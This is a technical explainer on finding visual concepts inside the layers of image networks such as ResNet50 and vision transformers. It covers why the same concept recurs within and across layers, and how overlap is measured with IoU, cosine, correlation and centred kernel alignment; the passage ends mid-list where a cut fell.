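# Overlapping concepts in the layers of vision networks, and the penalties that separate them

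## What a concept segment is and how concepts are found in a network's layers

Concept-based explanation describes an image classifier's decisions in terms of recurring visual properties, such as colours, textures, parts and whole objects. It developed as an alternative to the saliency map, a heatmap that shows which pixels most influence a decision but not which of their visual properties matter. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a test in which 50 people judged whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed under it. The test involved only two models, but almost everyone judged correctly when given concept scores, compared with 52% when given saliency maps, which is about what guessing would produce.

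These methods often return the same concept more than once, either within one layer of the network or across different layers. Researchers have tried to prevent this with penalties, which are extra terms in a training objective that grow when two concepts resemble each other. Such a penalty may remove a flaw of the method or disturb something the network needs, depending on what the layers contain.

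### One photograph in a ResNet50

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet50, a network that turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, such as one of a bird with a white head, into scores for 1,000 classes. The network is old, but much of the work on visual concepts still uses it. It has 50 layers with trained weights. A layer is one step of computation, and its output feeds the next step.

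Nearly all of these layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over its input and records how well the input matches the weights at each position. A kernel that detects circles therefore detects them anywhere in the image, as *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains. Each kernel produces a grid of numbers called a channel, and a layer's stacked channels form its feature map. The first convolution in ResNet50 applies 64 kernels, each 7 pixels square, at every second pixel, producing 64 channels of 112 by 112 numbers.

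The remaining convolutions form four stages. Papers on concepts usually call the output of each stage a "layer", so layer 3 of a ResNet50 is the output of the third stage.

| Layer | Positions | Channels | Pixels between neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 |

After layer 4 the network averages each channel over its 49 positions and computes the class scores from the 2,048 averages.

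A feature map can be read by channel or by position. Layer 3's map is a stack of 1,024 small pictures, one per channel, each with high values where some pattern occurs. It is also a grid of 196 activation vectors, one per position, each with 1,024 numbers that describe that place in the photograph.

The size of that place depends on the receptive field, the region of the input that can affect a given number in a feature map. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the field's size for common networks. A number from the first convolution depends on 7 by 7 pixels. By the end of ResNet50 the field is 483 pixels across, according to a table in the documentation of the paper's accompanying software, *receptive field*. That is more than twice the width of the photograph, so in principle every position in layer 4 can respond to every pixel. However, some pixels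 influence a position much more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence has a Gaussian distribution and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. A position in layer 4 therefore still corresponds roughly to a place in the picture, such as the bird's head.

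ResNet50 also has skip connections. It groups its convolutions into blocks of three and adds the input of each block to the block's output:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

Here $x$ is the feature map that enters the block and $F(x)$ is what the three convolutions compute from it. The addition is done channel by channel, so channel 40 after the block is channel 40 before it plus a correction. He and colleagues found that these corrections are generally small. When the number of channels changes between stages, the block adds a linear projection of $x$ instead of $x$ itself.

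### Concepts and concept vectors

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines concepts as abstract entities that people can understand, that many images share and that bear directly on the task. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues) defines them as patterns that the model has learned and that people can associate with visual attributes. The second definition is better suited to studying overlap because it places concepts inside the network, as recurring visual properties that its activations encode.

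Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, concede that a concept is difficult to define precisely and instead list three desirable properties. A concept should be meaningful on its own, important for the prediction, and coherent. Coherence means that examples of a concept should look alike and should look different from examples of other concepts. Duplicate concepts fail this last condition, even if each one is clear.

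A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents a concept. The best-known method for finding one comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and images that do not, then passes both sets through the network up to the chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations, and the concept vector $c$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The user can choose the concept after the network has been trained.

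To measure whether the concept matters for class $k$, TCAV nudges the activation of each image of that class in the direction $c$ and counts how often the class score rises:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images of class } k \text{ with } \nabla f_k \cdot c > 0}{\text{number of images of class } k}$$

The term $\nabla f_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. The concept score depends only on the sign of the effect, not its size, which matters when two concept vectors point in nearly the same direction.

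### Two meanings of "concept segment"

The phrase "concept segment" can refer to a piece of the network or to a piece of a picture.

*MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) uses "concept segment" to mean a group of channels. It divides a layer's feature map along the channels into blocks of equal size and treats each block as carrying one concept. In ResNet50, each block has 32 channels, so layer 3 has 32 blocks. "Channel segment" is a clearer name for these blocks. Each one covers the same channels, such as 97 to 128, for every image.

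An image segment is a region of pixels that a method assigns to a concept, and it varies from image to image. In a photograph of a bird, it might cover the head. *SegDiscover* (Huang, Chen and Rudin, 2022) defines segments most strictly, using a function that maps every pixel to exactly one concept from a fixed list. Other methods let large and small segments cover the same pixels.

Segments of either kind can be disjoint and still overlap in meaning. Two channel segments of one layer never share a channel, but both may respond to white heads. Similarly, a method may assign two patches of the same sky to different concepts, even if the patches share no pixels.

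### Four ways of finding concepts

ACE, a method from Ghorbani and colleagues, takes 50 images of one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, fills the surroundings with grey and records the activations in a late layer. It then clusters the segments into 25 groups by the similarity of their activations, discards outlying segments and rare groups, and scores each remaining group with TCAV. The groups made sense to 30 participants, who picked out a foreign segment among six in 99% of cases, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues object that the grey filling and the resizing distort the activations, and that ACE doesn't account for the information it discards. Their method finds segments with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation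 network, and masks out the surroundings inside the vision network's layers instead of filling them with grey in the image.

CRAFT, from Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaces segments with plain rectangular crops and clustering with factorisation. It collects the activations of $n$ crops in a matrix $A$, one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes close to it:

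$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert^2$$

The columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, and each row of $U$ holds the amounts of every concept in one crop. A crop can therefore contain several concepts at once, which ACE's clusters do not allow. To estimate a concept's importance, CRAFT randomly varies the amounts in $U$, rebuilds the activations and measures how much the class score changes. If a concept remains hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations again in an earlier layer. In a test, this second step raised the rate at which 37 lay participants spotted a crop that did not belong from 61% to 67%. Among 36 experts, the gain was not statistically significant.

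A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats this and CRAFT's factorisation as instances of one problem, that of finding directions whose sparse combinations approximate the activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a typical case. Each image patch arrives as a vector $x$ of 768 numbers, and the autoencoder turns it into a vector $z$ of 8,192 feature values and back again:

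$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the average size of the entries of $z$, which keeps most entries at or near zero. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports from earlier work that such features in vision models can correspond to object parts, textures and attributes. The aircraft autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance in unseen activations. This is not evidence against duplicates, because two copies of a dictionary vector reconstruct an activation as well as one. The 8,192 vectors also cannot all be orthogonal to one another, because a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 that are.

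ProtoPNet, from Chen, Li and colleagues' *This Looks Like That* (2018), learns its concepts while it learns to classify. Its convolutions reduce a photograph to a 7 by 7 grid of activation vectors. It also learns a set of concept prototypes, which are reference vectors of the same length (*Human-aligned Deep Learning*, 2025). The network compares every prototype with all 49 positions, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class. To show a prototype to a person, ProtoPNet displays the training-image patch closest to it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds explanations of the prototypes themselves.

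### Post-hoc and built-in explanation, and faithfulness

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders explain a network post hoc. They extract concepts after training, and this does not change how the network classifies. ProtoPNet's explanation is built in, because it computes its answer from the similarities to its prototypes. MCPNet's explanation is also built in, but its prototypes come from several layers.

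Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. One way to test it is to intervene on the network's activations. Fel and colleagues rebuilt the activations without the most important concepts and recorded the change in the class score. The score changed more steeply when they ranked concepts by CRAFT's measure than when they ranked them by TCAV, which suggests that CRAFT's ranking better reflects how much each concept affects the score.

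The other test is whether the concepts suffice to reproduce the network's outputs. Yeh and colleagues express this as a completeness score:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concept scores alone} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{chance}}$$

A score of 1 means that the concepts contain all the information the network needs to reach its accuracy. Removing a single concept can lower the score from 1 to 0. For example, if the class depends on whether an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no features is present, all $m$ concepts together score 1 and any $m-1$ of them score 0. Duplicating a concept does not change the score, because the copy adds no information.

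Wang and colleagues argue that built-in explanations are more faithful than post-hoc ones. Their argument holds for the classifier's arithmetic, but a concept may still not mean what its label or sample images suggest. Sinha and Zhang cite a study of concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then use them to predict the class. The models still output values for a concept after the experimenters had masked the part of the image that showed it.

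### Two concepts, one white head

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on photographs of 200 bird species, with and without a penalty on similarity between the channel segments of a layer. They looked at the images to which each prototype responded most. Without the penalty, prototypes 4 and 5 of layer 3 both picked out bird heads with white colouring, and prototypes 1 and 5 of layer 2 both seemed to respond to edges. Wang and colleagues based these descriptions on their own reading of a few sample images. An explanation that used both prototypes in either pair would list two reasons that look the same to a reader.

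Such repetition takes up places that other concepts could fill. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measured it in models that place images and words in a shared space. The 25 most active concepts of a class fell into a median of 16 groups of related words, or 9 when the researchers removed a module that regulates how much each concept contributes. The groups are broad, typically with about 110 terms, so treating concepts in the same group as duplicates probably overstates the repetition.

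Duplicates also distort the importance scores of concepts, in a direction that depends on the scoring rule. Suppose an activation contains six units of a vector for "white head", and a method returns this vector twice. It may assign three units to each copy, or five to one and one to the other, and the reconstruction is equally good. If importance is measured by deleting a concept, deleting one copy removes only part of the white head, so each copy appears less important than the concept is. TCAV overstates the concept's importance because it counts only signs, so both copies receive the full score and the white head appears twice among the strongest reasons.

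In one such case, reported by Ghorbani and colleagues, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. The researchers left open whether the network represents the three differently or whether one "ocean" concept would be enough. Looking at the images cannot settle this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of zebra stripes and boarfish stripes, which are alike in meaning but may play quite different roles in a model that has to tell the two animals apart.

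## How overlap between concepts is measured

Sample images often don't show clearly whether two concepts are duplicates, so researchers also calculate how much the concepts overlap. Two concepts may cover the same pixels, point in the same direction in a layer's activation space, respond to the same images, or sort a collection of images in the same way. A pair can score high on one of these kinds of overlap and zero on another.

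### Shared pixels

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two image segments $A$ and $B$, each a set of pixels in the same image:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions without a common pixel. It also depends on the sizes of the regions. Suppose one concept covers a bird that fills 50% of the photograph and another covers the bird's head, which fills 5%. The head lies entirely inside the bird, but the IoU is only 5/50, or 0.10. Containment divides by the smaller region instead:

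$$\mathrm{containment}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Containment is 1 for the head and the bird. High containment with a low IoU usually indicates a part and its whole, which may be worth listing separately in an explanation. Containment is uninformative when one region covers almost the entire image, because nearly every other region lies inside it.

Comparing the pixels covered by concepts from a network's layers requires a mask for each concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) set a threshold for each channel that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across a dataset. They mark the positions above this threshold and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. They compare these masks with hand-labelled regions, but the same calculation works for the masks of two concepts.

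The IoU over many images can be computed by averaging the IoU of each image or by pooling the pixels of all images before dividing. Pooling gives more weight to images with large regions. If two masks coincide on 100 pixels in one image and mark 10 separate pixels each in another, the pooled IoU is 100/120, or 0.83, while the average is 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi found that masks from a single channel scored 0 on many individual images, often because no activation passed the threshold, and these zeros were not visible in the pooled score.

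### Masks from different layers

Once enlarged, masks from any layer have the same size, so IoU can compare layers that differ in their numbers of channels and positions. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, built a similarity score on this. They extracted concept vectors from each layer with ICE, a method that factorises activations into non-negative matrices, as CRAFT does. Each concept then gives a map of its strength at every position of a test image. The researchers scaled this map to values between 0 and 1, enlarged it and kept the pixels above a threshold of 0.25. Their unsupervised concept similarity is the average IoU of the masks $M_i$ and $M_j$ over $N$ test images:

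$$\mathrm{UCS}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{IoU}(M_i^k, M_j^k)$$

The researchers applied the score to three object detectors, YOLOv5s, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which use different convolutional networks but were all trained on the COCO photo collection. In the first experiment, they extracted five concepts per layer from 100 celebrity portraits in the CelebA collection and compared the masks on another 100. In one layer of each detector, the concepts for hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background matched one to one. The second experiment used COCO photographs of people, with ten concepts per layer extracted from 300 images. The concepts for legs, heads and background matched, but others had no counterpart or no clear meaning.

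The one-to-one match does not hold for every pair of layers. The researchers chose those layers after inspecting the masks and scores, and in other pairs a concept had several possible counterparts or none. Portraits also vary little, which makes matching easier, and Mikriukov and colleagues recommend homogeneous images for such comparisons.

The scores also depend on the threshold. Raising it shrinks the masks and changes their overlap, although the concepts for the upper and lower face remained fairly stable. In ResNet50, a mask from layer 4 also has much lower resolution than one from layer 1, so their outlines of the same bird's head will differ. The researchers suggest that future work compare the maps directly, without a threshold.

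Even perfect masks show only where a concept occurs. Concepts for white colouring and feathered texture may cover the same head and have an IoU of 1, while two concepts that cover separate patches of the same sky have an IoU of 0.

### The angle between concept vectors

For two concept vectors in the same layer, researchers can compare directions without using any images:

$$\cos(c,d) = \frac{c \cdot d}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

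The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

Fong and Vedaldi measured the cosines between concept vectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. For each named concept, they learned a weight for every channel so that the weighted channels marked the concept's pixels. These weights formed the concept's vector. The vector for "dog" had a cosine of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse". They also learned vectors for detecting whether an image contained a concept, without locating it. With these vectors, the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "muzzle" at 0.73 and "paw" at 0.65. The cosine therefore depends on how the vectors are learned as well as on the network. There is also no obvious value above which two concepts count as duplicates, since even distinct concepts such as "dog" and "cat" can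 have a high cosine.

The cosine is undefined between layers of different width. Layer 4 of ResNet50 has twice as many channels as layer 3, so concept vectors from the two layers have no dot product. Between separate networks, the cosine is not meaningful even when the widths match, because channel 40 of one network has no particular relation to channel 40 of the other. Fong and Vedaldi avoid the problem by comparing relations between concepts. For each network, they calculate the cosines between all pairs of 501 named concepts, then measure how far the two tables of cosines differ. This can show that the concepts of dog and cat are related similarly in both networks, but it requires a shared list of concepts and does not identify an unnamed concept in one layer as a copy of a concept in another.

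A single vector may also be a poor summary of a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, fitted a separate vector for each image that contained a concept. In DETR, an object detector, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks formed overlapping groups. A network may represent nearby and distant cars differently. The usual method instead fits one vector to all the images, and the researchers report that 50 to 100 images are enough to average out smaller sub-concepts. The cosine between one "car" vector and one "truck" vector therefore cannot show that the network represents only some cars like trucks.

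### Activations that rise and fall together

Correlation compares how strongly two concepts respond to the same images. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be their activations on image $k$, for example the highest value at any position, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the averages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)(b_k-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (b_k-\bar b)^2}}$$

Suppose two concepts are each a single channel, with activations $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(2,1,4,3)$ on four images. Both channels average 2.5, and subtracting this average gives $(-1.5,-0.5,0.5,1.5)$ and $(-0.5,-1.5,1.5,0.5)$. Multiplying the two channels image by image gives 0.75 each time, for a total of 3. The squares add up to 5 for each channel, so the correlation is $3/\sqrt{5 \times 5} = 0.6$.

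The cosine between the same two channels is 0, because each channel is a separate axis of the activation space. If a concept's activation is the dot product of its vector with the layer's activation vector, the two measures are related by

$$r = \frac{c^{\mathsf T}\Sigma d}{\sqrt{c^{\mathsf T}\Sigma c}\,\sqrt{d^{\mathsf T}\Sigma d}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations. The correlation is certain to equal the cosine only if the activations vary equally and without correlation along all axes. Otherwise, concept vectors at right angles can respond to the same images.

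Correlation uses only one number per image from each concept, so it works between layers of any width. Mikriukov and colleagues used it to compare their three detectors a second time. They trained TCAV vectors for chosen concepts, such as heads and legs, in every layer they compared. In each layer, they calculated the cosine between each concept's vector and the activations of each of 200 test images. They then correlated each concept's cosines in one layer with its cosines in another, and averaged the correlations over the concepts.

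Layers at similar relative depths tended to match best. Faster R-CNN was an exception, because two groups of its layers, one at the beginning and one in the middle, resembled the same layers of the other detectors. Mikriukov and colleagues concluded that this network captures the same information in both places. The two groups could also capture different information about the same images, because properties that occur together produce similar lists. If every white-headed bird in the test set has a yellow beak, concepts for the head and the beak will correlate strongly, and a more varied set of images would separate them.

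Correlation can also overlook duplicates. A sparse autoencoder with two copies of a "white head" vector may activate one copy for some photographs and the other copy for the rest. The copies' activations then correlate negatively, although both mean the same thing. A correlation of zero also does not establish that two concepts are independent. The lists $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(4,1,1,4)$ have a correlation of 0, but the first determines the second.

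### Centred kernel alignment

A channel segment has many activations for each image, and two segments may spread the same information differently over their channels. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) allows for this by comparing how two sets of features arrange the same images, so the features do not have to correspond. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it as a measure for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

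The calculation begins with a matrix $X$ that has one row per image and one column per activation in the first segment. A matrix $Y$ contains the second segment's activations for the same $n$ images. After subtracting each column's average, one computes

$$K = XX^{\mathsf T}, \qquad L = YY^{\mathsf T}$$

Entry $K_{ij}$ is large when the first segment responds to images $i$ and $j$ in a similar way, and $L_{ij}$ has the same meaning for the second segment. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. CKA divides the result by the value that each table has with itself:

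$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

This version is called linear CKA because it measures the similarity of two images by a dot product. For the channels $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(2,1,4,3)$, the products of the centered values sum to 3, so $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$ is $3^2 = 9$ and $\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$ is 9/9, or 1. The HSIC of each channel with itself is 25/9, so CKA is 9/25, or 0.36. For any two single channels, CKA is the square of their correlation. It therefore doesn't depend on the correlation's sign, and $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(4,3,2,1)$ have a CKA of 1.

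For larger segments, Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator of CKA is the sum of squared covariances between every channel of one segment and every channel of the other. Reordering the channels, rotating the activation space or multiplying all activations by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction more than another changes it. The researchers wanted this sensitivity because a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all representations once they have as many independent features as images.

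"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on ten copies of a small network trained from different random starting weights. For each layer, the test checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. Linear CKA found the right layer in 99.3% of cases, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for measures based on canonical correlation. On Transformers, all the measures identified corresponding layers to some degree.

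Matching whole layers is easier to interpret than matching concepts. Suppose one channel segment responds to white heads and another to yellow feet, and the same bird species have both. Both segments group the same photographs together, so $K$ and $L$ are similar and CKA is high, even though the segments respond to different places and properties. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly warns that a high CKA between whole layers shows that they arrange the inputs alike, but not that one is a copy of the other.

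CKA can also be low when two segments share a concept. The directions in which activations vary most dominate the score, so a weak shared concept has little effect on it if the strong concepts differ. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which removing the low-variance directions hardly affected CKA, even when it substantially reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations.

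### Too few images

The CKA formula above is biased upwards when there are many features and few images. The diagonal of $K$ contains each image's similarity to itself, which is large whether or not the two segments agree. With few images, these entries dominate both tables and make them look alike.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of unrelated random data. If both sets have $P$ features and there are $N$ images, it reduces to

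$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

A channel segment in layer 3 of ResNet50 has 32 channels at 196 positions, or 6,272 activations per image. Two unrelated random segments of this size would score 0.99 on 64 images and still score 0.39 on 10,000 images. Neighbouring activations in a real network are similar, which lowers the effective number of features, so the bias is probably smaller.

Murphy and colleagues also compared ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, with recordings of brain activity from people who had viewed the same pictures. They then shuffled which recordings went with which pictures. The biased score stayed almost as high, while a debiased version fell to zero. A study of language models, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), found that adding noise could increase the biased score.

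The debiased version sets the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, which gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and replaces HSIC with an unbiased estimate. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, use this form, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1 = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left(\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\mathbf 1\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right)$$

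They average these estimates over batches of 256 images before dividing to obtain CKA, so the result does not depend on the batch size. Wang and colleagues apply the same estimator to training batches in their penalty on similar channel segments.

A debiased score can still be unreliable when the sample is small. On the four images in the example, the debiased score is 1.00, although the correlation is 0.6. Errors in the HSIC estimate average out over many samples, but the error in any one sample can be large. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, while a version that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. Recording only some of a layer's features can introduce further bias, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and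 Features* (2025).

### Outliers and manipulated scores

A few unusual images can change CKA considerably, even in a large sample. Davari and colleagues calculated what happens when some images' activations move a long way in one direction while the rest stay in place. Consider the channel $(1,2,3,4)$ and a copy in which the last value grows without limit. The biased CKA between them falls from 1 towards 0.6, even though three of the four images are unchanged. The fall is greater in larger samples, because the limiting score contains the factor

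$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the smaller group's share of the images. For one outlier among 10,000 images, this factor is about 0.0001, and Davari and colleagues expect the remaining factors to be too small in practice to compensate.

Such a shift does not affect the network's output if the weights of the next layer are at right angles to the direction of the shift. The researchers also developed an optimisation procedure that could make CKA high or low without significantly changing a network's behaviour. A penalty on CKA could therefore fall without the concepts becoming more distinct.

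Outliers can also make representations look more similar than they are. Davari and colleagues cite work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images. A useful check is to recalculate the score without the images that have the largest activations. Davari and colleagues also note that CKA does not obey the triangle inequality, which makes it risky to group concepts by chains of similar pairs. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes an alternative, partly in response to these doubts about CKA, that approximates the curved surface the data lie on.

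### Which measure detects which overlap

Two measures together often give more information than either alone. For example, a high correlation with a low IoU suggests that two properties, such as white heads and yellow feet, occur in the same photographs but in different places.

| Kind of overlap | Measures that detect it | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts cover the same pixels | IoU, containment | Cosine |
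| A part lies inside a whole | Containment | IoU |
| Two concepts cover separate patches of the same sky | Cosine between their vectors | IoU, containment |
| A method divides one concept between two parallel vectors and uses only one of them per image | Cosine | Correlation, IoU |
| Two concepts respond to the same images, in one layer or in different layers | Correlation, CKA | Cosine |
| Two channel segments hold the same information, spread differently over their channels | CKA | Correlation between single channels |

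## Why the same concept appears more than once

A list of extracted concepts can contain repeats for two reasons. In network repetition, the network itself holds the same information in several places, such as layers 2 and 3, or two channel segments of one layer. In extraction repetition, the network holds the information once, but the extraction method returns it several times.

Network repetition and extraction repetition have different remedies. Reducing network repetition means changing the network, for example by retraining it with a penalty. Extraction repetition may disappear when a researcher changes only a setting of the extraction method, such as the number of clusters. Running the method again with other settings is therefore a useful first check, although too few clusters can also merge concepts that the network represents separately.

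The network and the method used to find concepts often both contribute to the repetition. If a concept persists through ten layers of the network and the method examines each layer separately, the method lists the concept ten times.

### How skip connections carry concepts forward

Because of ResNet50's skip connections, the feature map after $L$ blocks of a stage is the map that entered the stage plus a series of corrections:

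$$x_L = x_0 + F_1(x_0) + F_2(x_1) + \dots + F_L(x_{L-1})$$

ResNet50 also sets negative values to zero after each addition, a step the formula omits. Suppose the activation vector at one position of $x_0$ contains six units of a vector for "white head". Those six units remain in every later map of the stage unless a block subtracts them, so later blocks don't have to detect the white head again.

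Vision transformers (ViTs) have skip connections too. A ViT cuts the photograph into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. An extra token, the class token, represents the whole image. Each block first exchanges information between tokens through self-attention, then processes each token separately with a small network. A skip connection bypasses each step. Tokens keep the same length from the first block to the last, so a concept vector from an early layer is still a valid direction in the final one.

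*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of the vector carried by a skip connection with the size of the correction the block adds to it. The ratio was much higher in a ViT than in ResNet50. In the first half of the ViT, the class token came mainly through the skip connections, while the blocks contributed more to the patch tokens. In the second half, this pattern reversed. The ratio measures only the relative size of a block's correction, and even a small correction can cancel a weak concept.

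An intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained several ViTs, each without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had little similarity to the layers after it, but layers on the same side of the block still resembled one another. Leaving the connections out of a middle block also lowered performance by 4%.

A block can also add information that resembles what the skip connection already carries. *Teaching Matters* (2022) used CKA to compare the skip connection with the output of self-attention. In ViTs trained on labels or captions, the two carried similar information in the early blocks and very different information later. In MoCo and DINO, two ViTs trained without labels, they remained similar at every depth. So how much a block repeats its input depends partly on how the network was trained.

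### Similarity maps of whole networks

Researchers often calculate CKA for every pair of layers in a network and draw the results as a map. Kornblith and colleagues found that layers with feature maps of the same size were more alike than layers from different stages. In a network eight times deeper than their basic one, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last layer. Classifiers trained on each layer also stopped improving less than halfway through that network.

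Nguyen and colleagues drew such maps for ResNets of many widths and depths, trained mainly on small images from CIFAR-10. In the smaller networks, the map looked like a checkerboard, because feature maps taken after a skip connection resembled one another more than they resembled those inside a block. In wider or deeper networks, a large square of almost identical layers appeared, mostly in the last two stages. Narrower networks developed the same square when trained on less data, which suggests that it arises when a network's capacity is large relative to its training data.

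The researchers traced the square to the first principal component, the direction in which a layer's activations vary most. In these layers it accounted for much of the variance and stayed nearly the same across them. When they removed it, the square almost vanished. Deleting blocks from the middle stage of such a network hardly changed its accuracy, so these layers repeated one another to some extent. Skip connections cannot be the only cause, because networks without them produced similar squares.

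A square on the map can also make the layers appear to share more concepts than they do. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen and Raghu (2022) found that a small group of images with similar, simple image statistics dominates these layers. The group can differ between copies of a network that start from different random weights. High CKA may therefore reflect one property of a few images, while the concepts for other images change from layer to layer.

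Raghu and colleagues compared four ViTs and two ResNets, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images. The ResNets' maps divided into stages, while the early and late layers of the ViTs were much more alike. The lower half of a ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of a ViT's, so the ResNet needed more layers to reach a similar arrangement of the images. The researchers used a debiased estimate of CKA, which corrects for having too few images but not for the influence of a few dominant images.

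In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each token in one layer and the same token in another. In a wide range of ViTs, the layers fell into a few consecutive phases, with high similarity inside each phase. Similar activations do not prove that the layers perform the same computation, so the researchers tested this by building substitutes for the networks. Each substitute replaces all the layers of a phase with a single block applied several times, and it must reproduce the activations of every original layer as well as the output.

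For DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels, two such blocks preserved 96% of the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's output, and three preserved 98%. In a separate test, swapping DINOv2's layers within a phase preserved accuracy, but replacing a layer with one from another phase made it collapse.

These results are stronger evidence that the network repeats itself than a similarity map alone. But they concern the layers' operation, and repeating an operation can still change the concepts at each step. The amount of repetition also depends on a training setting called stochastic depth, which skips each layer with a fixed probability. Raising this probability made the layers of small ViTs more alike, and the substitutes then reproduced them more accurately.

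### Which concepts persist and which are new

A similarity map gives one number per pair of layers and does not identify the concepts they share. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, therefore compare individual features. They train a separate sparse autoencoder on the class token at each layer and at several points during training. For a feature in one layer, they calculate two scores:

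- They apply the same autoencoder to another layer and check whether the feature ranks the images in the same order.
- They search the other layer's own autoencoder for the feature with the most similar ranking.

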